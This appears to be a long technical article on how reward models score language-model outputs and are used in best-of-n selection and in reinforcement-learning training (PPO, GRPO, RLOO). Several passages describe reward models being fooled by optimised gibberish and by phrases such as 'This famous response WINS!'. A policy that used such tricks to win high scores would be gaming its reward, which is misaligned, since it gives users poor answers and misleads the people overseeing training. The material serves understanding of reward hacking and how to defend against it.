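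There are few enough single-token responses that a reward model can score them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard. For the question about the greatest thing ever, they scored every token, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. This came to about 256,000 tokens for each model built on Gemma and 128,000 for each built on Llama 3.

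The table shows some of the highest and lowest tokens for two of the models, both from the same developer:

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | Slurs, words for violent crimes, "Hitler", "pathologist" | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

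The highest-scoring tokens are reasonable answers, so a complete search does not always end in nonsense. They are also better one-word answers than a language model's most probable next tokens. When the researchers listed the most probable next tokens for fine-tuned models, common words such as "The" and "A" ranked so high that the lists were uninformative. The reward model scores each token as a complete answer, and "The" is a poor one even though it is a good way to begin a sentence.

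Some of the scores were odd. "Miraculous" scored higher than "miracle", although only the noun fits the question. "Sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own, scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever, as did "depends" and "impossible". Among the low-scoring words, the Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, so reward models learn to give the names themselves low scores.

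For longer responses, the researchers used a program that starts with some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. They ran it on the Gemma-based model with the question "What is the best thing ever?" One of the highest-scoring results ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" When the question was about the worst thing ever, one result included the phrase "This famous response WINS!" Many of the results were ungrammatical. The program is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring text possible, but that text must score at least as high as anything the program found.

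Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. The model correctly gave random tokens a much lower average score (−3.42) than answers from GPT-5 (17.48). But when the researchers searched for gibberish with high scores, what they found averaged 33.64 with one version of their method and 43.78 with another, well above the average for GPT-5's answers.

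High-scoring bad responses can also be readable. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to find responses that one reward model gives a high score and another gives a very low one. The disagreement makes these responses more likely to be poor answers, and a filter for gibberish would not necessarily catch them.

### Could a company sell the score as a verdict?

A company could offer the reward model as a grader instead of an assistant, so that a user pastes in some text and gets a score. NVIDIA already offers developers something close to this. Its *Model Overview* for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward describes a model that predicts the quality of AI responses and is "ready for commercial use". The model accepts up to 4,096 tokens of text and returns a single decimal number. NVIDIA tells developers to make sure that the model meets the requirements of their industry and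 use case.

A reward model would be most useful to someone with two responses to the same request, such as two drafts of a reply to a customer. It could estimate which draft people would prefer, with a larger gap between the scores indicating more confidence. The drafts would need to resemble the responses in the training data, which usually come mostly from language models, so the score for a human-written draft might be less reliable.

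A score for one text alone would be hard to interpret, because training determines only the differences between scores. In Skywork's apple example, the correct answer scored 13.69 with one reward model and 0.56 with the other. The gap was larger in the single-token study, where the average score was about −30 for one reward model and 17 for another.

The company could convert scores into percentiles, which are easier to read, but a high percentile doesn't mean that an answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long response to a mathematics problem that scored higher than 99.8 percent of all the responses scored. It had many steps of reasoning, but its final answer was wrong and it ignored the required format. A user who couldn't do the mathematics would be unable to detect the error from the score. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their remedy, so it doesn't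 show how often such mistakes happen.

Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He meant that it gives high scores to the kinds of responses that raters tend to like, rather than checking whether a response solves the problem. What people like may be all the user needs to know about a joke or a birthday message, but a tax calculation also has to be correct.

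Reward models' rankings also match people's less closely for bad things than for good ones. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Across more than 7,000 items, the average rank correlation between a reward model and people was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This corresponds to putting roughly 65 percent of pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest.

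People and the reward models ranked some items very differently. People put the universe first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. One reward model's top item was "Sports bra". People ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Some disagreement was inevitable because the volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. Even so, a grader with this bias could mark down an essay for mentioning a minority group, and the user would see only a lower score.

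The score also comes without an explanation. The wrong answer about the apples scored −9.19, but a student couldn't learn from that score that Jane should have counted herself. A language model can write an assessment that identifies the mistake, although its explanation may be wrong.

### Three claims that people confuse

**A reward model cannot write an answer.** The standard design takes a text and returns one number. Even if it predicted people's choices perfectly for every pair of texts, a user who asked it a question would get only a number. More training data or a larger network would not change this.

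**A reward model is not reliable enough to trust on its own.** How reliable it is depends on the task. It may be good enough to choose between two ordinary emails but far too unreliable to pick the best of all possible texts. Its reliability can also improve. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on the gibberish that theirs wrongly scored highly. Even if that worked, the resulting model would grade text better but still could not write it.

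A reward model can be useful outside training. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to prepare a fair comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. GPT-3 follows instructions better when a suitable introduction comes before the user's prompt, so two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good introductions and submitted their best two. The team chose the introduction that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward model score, but did not train GPT-3 on those scores. A reward model can also choose among several responses in a product, as long as another model writes them.

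## Can a reward model run inside a product, next to a model that writes?

Yes. A language model can write several responses to a user's prompt, and a reward model can then choose which one the user sees. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of responses. Neither model needs further training.

### Best-of-n with four responses

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and n is 4. The policy samples four separate responses. The reward model reads the prompt together with each response and gives it a score:

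| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water | 1.2 |
| Buy a darker shirt | −0.4 |
| Blot, salt and rinse, with a warning that hot water can set the stain | 2.1 |
| A paragraph on the chemistry of wine, then "try a dry cleaner" | 0.3 |

The program shows the user the response with the warning and discards the rest. Its score is 0.9 higher than the runner-up's and 2.5 higher than the joke's, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 71 percent of labellers would prefer it to the runner-up and about 92 percent would prefer it to the joke.

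Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need scores with a fixed zero. However, it always selects a response, even when all four are bad. Rho's reward model can reject the whole set, and a customer service system could then pass the question to a human agent.

### How far does the choice move the policy?

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone but changes how likely the user is to see each response. Take a response that scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write for the prompt. To win, it has to beat the n − 1 other responses, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and there are n chances to draw it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by

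$$n\,u^{n-1}$$

With n = 4, a response that beats 90 percent of the alternatives becomes 2.9 times as likely. One that beats half of them becomes half as likely, and one that beats only 10 percent falls to 0.004 times its old probability. No response can become more than four times as likely.

The KL divergence, the usual measure of distance from the reference policy, is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that users receive. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among winning responses. This gives

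$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 4 the distance is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64, and for n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84.

| n | Distance from the reference policy | Highest possible win rate, by the reward model's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is close to the true distance when every response is improbable, as with long texts, but can be far off when there are few possible answers. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

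The win rates in the table compare best-of-n with a single response from the same model. Beirami and colleagues proved that this win rate can't exceed n/(n + 1). If a program draws n + 1 responses independently, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the highest is among the first n with probability n/(n + 1). This limit only applies when the reward model's scores decide which response wins. When people decide, the win rate improves much less, and at large n it can get worse.

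### What does it cost?

Each answer requires generating and scoring n responses. The scoring adds little expense if the reward model is small, but generating n responses multiplies the main expense of running a chatbot.

Best-of-n also delays the response. A chatbot normally displays words as it writes them, but with best-of-n it cannot display anything until the candidates are finished and scored. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a user waiting for a 300-token response sees nothing for six seconds.

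Generating the candidates in parallel keeps the delay from growing with their number, n, but only while they fit in memory. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 candidates on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so generating 3,840 at once would take 32 of them. They give 4 to 128 as practical values of n, but say that matching the best training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000.

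Their remedy, speculative rejection, drops weak candidates before they are finished. The program starts far more responses than the processor could complete. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished texts, and the program stops the lowest-scoring ones and continues the rest. It repeats this each time memory fills up, then returns the highest-scoring completed response.

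Suppose there are eight candidates of 400 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens in total. If the program drops four candidates after 100 tokens and two more after 200, it generates 800, then 400, then 400 tokens. The total is 1,600 tokens, half as many as before.

This works only if scores for unfinished text predict the final scores, which training on complete responses does not guarantee. Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation between the two. For one prompt with 1,000 responses, they calculated that a perfectly chosen cutoff would have saved about 85.5 percent of the tokens while keeping the response that eventually scored highest. That cutoff can't be known in advance, so a real program drops a fixed share of the responses each time and may lose the one that would have scored highest.

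Sun and colleagues found that speculative rejection still reached scores on one processor that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match, with Llama-3-8B as the writer and RM-Mistral-7B, a published reward model, as the scorer. In another test, they used a different scorer and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with those of best-of-120. Averaged over three writers, speculative rejection won 66 percent of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63 percent.

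Much of that advantage came from base models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three already trained to follow instructions, the figures were 55.5 and 53.4 percent. Its responses were shorter, which left fewer opportunities to drop candidates. This result is more relevant because companies normally use instruction-following models in products.

Rho's acceptance threshold can also save time, because the search can stop at the first acceptable response. In the film review experiment, this was 22 percent faster on average than ordinary best-of-n. The user may get a response that is only good enough, which matters less for a routine summary than for medical advice.

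### Steering the text as it is written

A reward model can also influence each token as the language model writes. The program takes the probability that the language model gives to a token and adjusts it according to the score:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) = \frac{P(\text{token})\, e^{\beta r}}{\text{sum of the same product over all candidate tokens}}$$

Here r is the score of the text so far with that token added, and β sets how much the score counts. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores of 0, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the new probabilities are 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. With β at 3, the second token's probability rises to 0.90. Rashid and colleagues use the logarithm of the numerator as their combined score.

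The user can read each token as soon as the program chooses it, but the program has to score several candidates at every step. With 20 candidate tokens per step, a 300-token response takes 6,000 scorings, compared with four for best-of-4.

As a compromise, the program can generate several versions of the next few words, keep the best and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar balance between score and distance with an n about ten times smaller.

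The right value of β depends on how reliable the scorer is. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. Each answer was a single letter, so they could calculate the adjusted probabilities exactly. They paired a model that answered 63.4 percent of the questions correctly with artificial scorers whose accuracy they controlled.

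The weights on the model and the scorer were set using 200 questions with known answers. The combination generally did better than either one alone. When the scorer was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on this test, the best value for its weight, β, was negative, because the answer it scored highest was usually wrong. A product with a fixed positive β would have favoured those wrong answers.

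For long responses, exact calculation is impractical because there are too many possible texts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino therefore return to sampling n complete candidates, but pick one of them at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked.

### Scorers that learned from people's judgements

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and answers questions with references. Its reward model was trained on about 16,000 human comparisons between two answers. The largest system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

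People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 percent of the time. Based on the reward model's scores, the figure could have been as high as 98 percent. Part of the difference may come from disagreement among people, who would not always choose the better answer even if the reward model always found it.

Training the same model against the reward model helped less. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58 percent of the time, and combining training with best-of-n was little better than best-of-n alone. *WebGPT* suggests several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which ones were useful. Training also makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

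A company that plans to use best-of-n can train the policy for it. Before training, *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) converts each response's score to the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower, then adjusts those shares to suit the selection method. Win rates measured after selection were 3 to 8 percent better than with other training methods.

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can use a larger model or generate more answers with a smaller one, so best-of-64 is not always the best choice. The efficient combinations in *WebGPT* were 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion.

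Google designed its LaMDA chatbot around judgements of single responses rather than rankings of several. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. Other crowdworkers checked whether responses broke a set of safety rules.

The same network writes the candidates and predicts these labels. The program first removes any candidate whose predicted safety is too low, then ranks the others by

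$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A bland reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 would score 3.3, while a livelier one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 3.7 and be chosen. Because the network has already processed each candidate while writing it, scoring takes only a few more tokens.

Labels for single responses make the safety filter possible. A predicted probability of 0.9 that a response is safe is meaningful without comparing that response to others, so the program can reject every candidate below 0.9.

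### A scorer that learned from users' behaviour

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested a scorer on Chai Research's live app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the scorer chose one. The chatbot had 6 billion parameters and the scorer in the main trial had 124 million, so scoring added little computation.

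The labels recorded whether users kept talking after reading a reply and whether they pressed the button to get a different one. The researchers trained three scorers on these signals, without any human rankings, and gave each scorer to a separate group of new users. They compared the results over 30 days with those for the same chatbot without a scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
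|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 percent of users would normally have returned on day 30, a 30.3 percent increase would bring that to about 13 percent. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the scorer that predicted both events may not really have been better than the one that predicted requests for a different reply. Both did clearly better than the one trained only to keep conversations going, even though that one produced the longest conversations.

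The trial is strong evidence that a small scorer can change how people use a product. The paper is partly unfinished, with "X%" where some results should be, but it reports the retention results in full.

In a separate test, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by another 13.6 percent. But Irvine and colleagues also found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a delay of two seconds by 6 percent. They stayed with four candidates because doubling the number also doubles the computation needed to generate them.

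Engagement is a poor substitute for a considered ranking. A labeller compares four responses before ranking them, while a Chai user reacts to a single reply, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its quality. The simplest label in the study marks the last reply in a conversation as unengaging. For an assistant, this would penalise the answer that solved the user's problem, since a satisfied user has no reason to continue. People may also return to an app more often than they would choose to on reflection, and the trial did not measure whether they were better off.

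### What do the large laboratories use?

Google's consumer assistant appears to use best-of-n, or to have used it in the past. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, says that Gemini drafts several versions of a response, checks each for safety, ranks the remaining drafts by quality, and shows the user the highest-scoring one or ones. Gizmodo described a button that let users open the other drafts.

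The same document says that Google trains Gemini with a reward model that learned from human preferences, but it doesn't say whether that model also ranks the drafts. Google could be using a smaller scorer for speed, or one trained on different data, and it may have changed the system since 2024.

*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A learned scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 attempts at each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent this way, and the scoring model kept improving results beyond the point where a majority vote among the attempts stopped helping. But Anthropic said this method was not available in the model it released.

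Seven months later, Anthropic used a similar method for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, a program discarded those that broke existing tests, and an "internal scoring model" picked one of the rest. The score rose from 77.2 to 82.0 percent. Anthropic's announcement does not separate the effect of the scorer from that of the tests, or describe how the company trained the scorer. It presents the method as a benchmark setting rather than a feature for customers.

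OpenHands, a developer of coding agents, describes its scorer in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*. The scorer is a language model with an added output layer that predicts a reward, the same basic design as an ordinary reward model. OpenHands trained it on whether finished code passed its tests, without human rankings. Using the scorer to choose among five attempts raised the agent's score from 60.6 to 66.4 percent, and OpenHands found it more effective than prompting an existing language model to choose.

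In programming, a scorer is useful even when tests are available, because several attempts may pass them all. The scorer estimates which of those attempts is most likely to be right. This is closer to checking an answer than to predicting what people like.

### Who uses published reward models?

A developer who wants to use best-of-n can use a published reward model instead of training one. Skywork, NVIDIA and others publish the weights of theirs, and Irvine and colleagues released their models and code. Many of the documented uses are in research. For example, Sun and colleagues used two published models, RM-Mistral-7B and ArmoRM, to choose responses.

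Malik and colleagues' results suggest that RewardBench 2 scores are a good guide to which reward model to use for best-of-n. A developer can also test a downloaded reward model directly, by showing people the responses it picks alongside single responses from the same writing model.

A reward model as large as NVIDIA's, which has 70 billion parameters, would cost more to run than many of the models whose responses it might judge. A developer can avoid hosting it by using another company's servers, but then has to send every candidate response there, along with the user's prompt, and wait for the scores.

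### Is a reward model only a training signal?

Karpathy's claim that a reward model is not much use as an assistant by itself still holds, because a language model writes the text in all of these systems. But reward models are useful for more than training. In WebGPT, using the reward model to choose among answers helped more than training against it.

| System | What the scorer learned from | Where it ran |
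|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons of two answers | Research system |
| LaMDA | Human labels for single responses | Chatbot described in a research paper |
| Chai | Users' behaviour | Live app |
| Gemini | Not disclosed | Live app, as of 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not disclosed | Benchmark |
| OpenHands | Results of software tests | Benchmark |

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a reward model trained on human rankings choosing responses in a mass-market product. Gemini may be an example, but Google has not said enough to confirm it.

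Companies can save money by using the reward model in training instead. A chatbot that answers a million prompts a day with best-of-4 writes three million extra responses daily. If training can make the policy's first response nearly as good as the best of four, the company pays for the improvement only once.

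## How does the score train the model that is released?

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy's weights. After training, the policy writes better responses without the reward model, so the company can release it alone.

### One training step

At each step of InstructGPT's training, the policy responded to 512 customer prompts and the reward model scored the responses. The program then split the scored responses into eight batches of 64 and adjusted the policy after each batch. Ouyang and colleagues ran about 500 steps, or 256,000 responses. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy responded to each one roughly eight times on average.

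Many newer methods sample several responses to the same prompt within one step. Take the four responses about the wine stain, which scored 1.2, −0.4, 2.1 and 0.3. Their average is 0.8. Subtracting this average, the baseline, from each score gives the response's advantage:

| Response | Score | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, salt and rinse | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
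| Buy a darker shirt | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.28 |
| Blot, salt and rinse, with a warning | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.38 |
| The chemistry of wine | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.53 |

Each response then changes the policy's weights according to

$$\text{change in weights} \propto \text{advantage} \times \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives response y for prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one in the opposite direction. The response with the warning gets the strongest push up, and the joke about the shirt gets nearly as strong a push down.

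The reward model contributes only the four numbers, and its own weights stay fixed. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the program can't directly calculate how each token affected the score. In the simplest methods, every token in a response therefore gets the same push, including the unhelpful ones. Over many samples, tokens that are equally common in good and bad responses get pushed both ways, and the pushes roughly cancel.

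### Where does the baseline come from?

In principle, training could use the raw scores. Adding a constant c to every score has no effect on the average update, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show in a short proof. The constant contributes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

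The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so no change in the weights can raise them all. But a training step samples only a few responses. If all the scores were around 10, the step would raise the probability of whichever responses were sampled, good or bad. Subtracting a baseline from the scores removes most of this noise.

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from an additional network called the value function, which takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final score. If it predicts 0.9 for the wine prompt, a response that scores 2.1 has an advantage of about 1.2. PPO also limits how much one step can change the policy. With InstructGPT's settings, PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability is 20 percent higher than when the policy generated the token.

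A value function takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually gives a score only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses their average score as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in the last column of the table. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train a major released model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

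A group baseline also solves a problem with the scores themselves. Rankings leave an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. If a constant c raises every score in the group, it raises the average by the same amount:

$$(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c) = r_i - \bar r$$

The constant disappears, and training uses only the differences that the rankings can determine. *DeepSeekMath* points out that group baselines therefore suit reward models trained on comparisons. PPO's value function can also remove the constants, but it has to learn them, and any errors in its predictions add noise.

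The group average includes the response's own score, which makes every advantage slightly too small. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), averages only the other responses. For the response with the warning, the others average 0.37, so the advantage is 1.73 instead of 1.3. Han and Hu show that if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its advantages are always (G − 1)/G times those of RLOO for a group of G responses, so a developer can make up the difference by taking larger steps.

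The proof that constants have no average effect assumes that the policy being trained also wrote the responses. Companies often use different software to generate responses and to train the policy, and the two give slightly different probabilities. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows that, with this mismatch, even a reward of 1 for every response, which contains no information, pulls the policy towards the generation software's version of it. The error can grow with each step.

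Subtracting the group average removes a per-prompt constant, whatever software is used. This reduces the unwanted pull but doesn't eliminate it, because the advantages average to zero over whole responses but not at every point within them. Halfway through a response that is going well, for example, the expected advantage is positive. Marek and Ryabinin subtract the remaining pull at each token. This worked as well as or better than the usual corrections when they made the mismatch worse by storing the writing model's numbers less precisely.

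### What is training trying to achieve?

If training only raised the score, it would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, which may be gibberish. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model at the start of this stage:

$$J(\pi) = \text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

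KL is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The policy that maximises this has a simple formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the full derivation, which starts by defining a new distribution:

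$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of π\*:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

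The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, whose probabilities are the reference policy's multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose there are only three possible responses, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Reference probability × e^score | Best probability |
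|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The third column of numbers adds up to 2.793, which is Z. Response C goes from least to most probable, but A still has a probability of 18 percent. The best policy has an average score of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, so its objective is 1.03. The reference policy has an average score of 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.7. A policy that always wrote C would score 2, but its penalty would be 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39.

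A response gains probability only if its score is higher than β log Z, which is 1.03 here. Response B's probability therefore falls slightly, even though its score is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. Adding a constant to all three scores would raise this threshold by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged, so per-prompt constants are harmless in the objective too.

A smaller β lets the policy move further. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives response C a probability of 0.80, and at β = 5 it gives 0.26. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. At that value, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the best policy would write almost nothing except the highest-scoring texts. InstructGPT was presumably still far from that policy when its training ended after 500 steps, so stopping early was probably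 an important restraint in addition to the penalty.

### Why not sample from the best policy directly?

Training is necessary even when the formula for the best policy is known, because calculating Z requires the score of every possible response, and there are far too many to score. Generating the response one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the correct probability of the first token depends on the scores of every response that begins with it.

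One exact method doesn't need Z. A program samples responses from the reference policy and keeps each with probability e^((r − m)/β), where m is the highest possible score. In the example, it would keep A 14 percent of the time, B 37 percent and C always, so it would need fewer than three attempts on average to keep one. With real text, nobody knows m, and responses that score close to it may be so rare that the program would hardly ever keep any.

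Methods that steer a model while it generates, such as the one Sargood and colleagues describe, approximate the same distribution without retraining. But they need a scorer every time someone uses the model.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights so that its ordinary next-token probabilities favour the kinds of responses that scored well. The trained policy can then write a single response, one token at a time, with the usual amount of computation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert counts four models in PPO training (the policy, the reward model, the fixed reference policy and the value function), but users need only the policy.

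### The result for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The reward model was larger than this InstructGPT model, but it only had to run during training.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the helpful prompt in 71 percent. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

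The preference for InstructGPT seems to hold with other labellers and prompts. The labellers who judged the models had also helped to train them, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using an early InstructGPT, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

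Training against the reward model also made the policy worse at some things, including standard tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with about eight pretraining examples for every scored response. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the added text.

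### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Not necessarily. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. In the following example, two reward models score the same three responses:

| Response | Probability of being written | True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
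|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The accurate reward model ranks all three responses correctly, while the other swaps A and B. But C's advantage over the average is only 0.013 with the accurate model, compared with 0.75 with the other, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards C, the best response, about 58 times as hard.

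The relevant quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary over the responses the policy generates. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. In the example, it is about 0.00006 for the accurate model and 0.14 for the other. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure their variance.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least

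$$\frac{C}{(\text{reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

The constant C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If the variance is one-eighth as large, the minimum time doubles. The bound applies to both the true quality and the score.

When all the probable responses have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the objective is almost flat. The researchers prove that the slope can change only slowly when the scores have such low variance, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

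They also prove that, for any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and fast with another that gets almost every pair wrong but gives a high score to one very good response. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to write but similar scores to those of another. These two theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, unlike a real language model, whose weights affect many responses at once.

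Best-of-n avoids this problem because it selects the candidate with the highest score, however small the gap, so Razin and colleagues could prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. In the example, if the candidates were A and B, best-of-n would correctly select B with the accurate model and wrongly select A with the other.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true preferences. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and adjusted all the models to a common scale.

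| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

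The compressed version was perfectly accurate but raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

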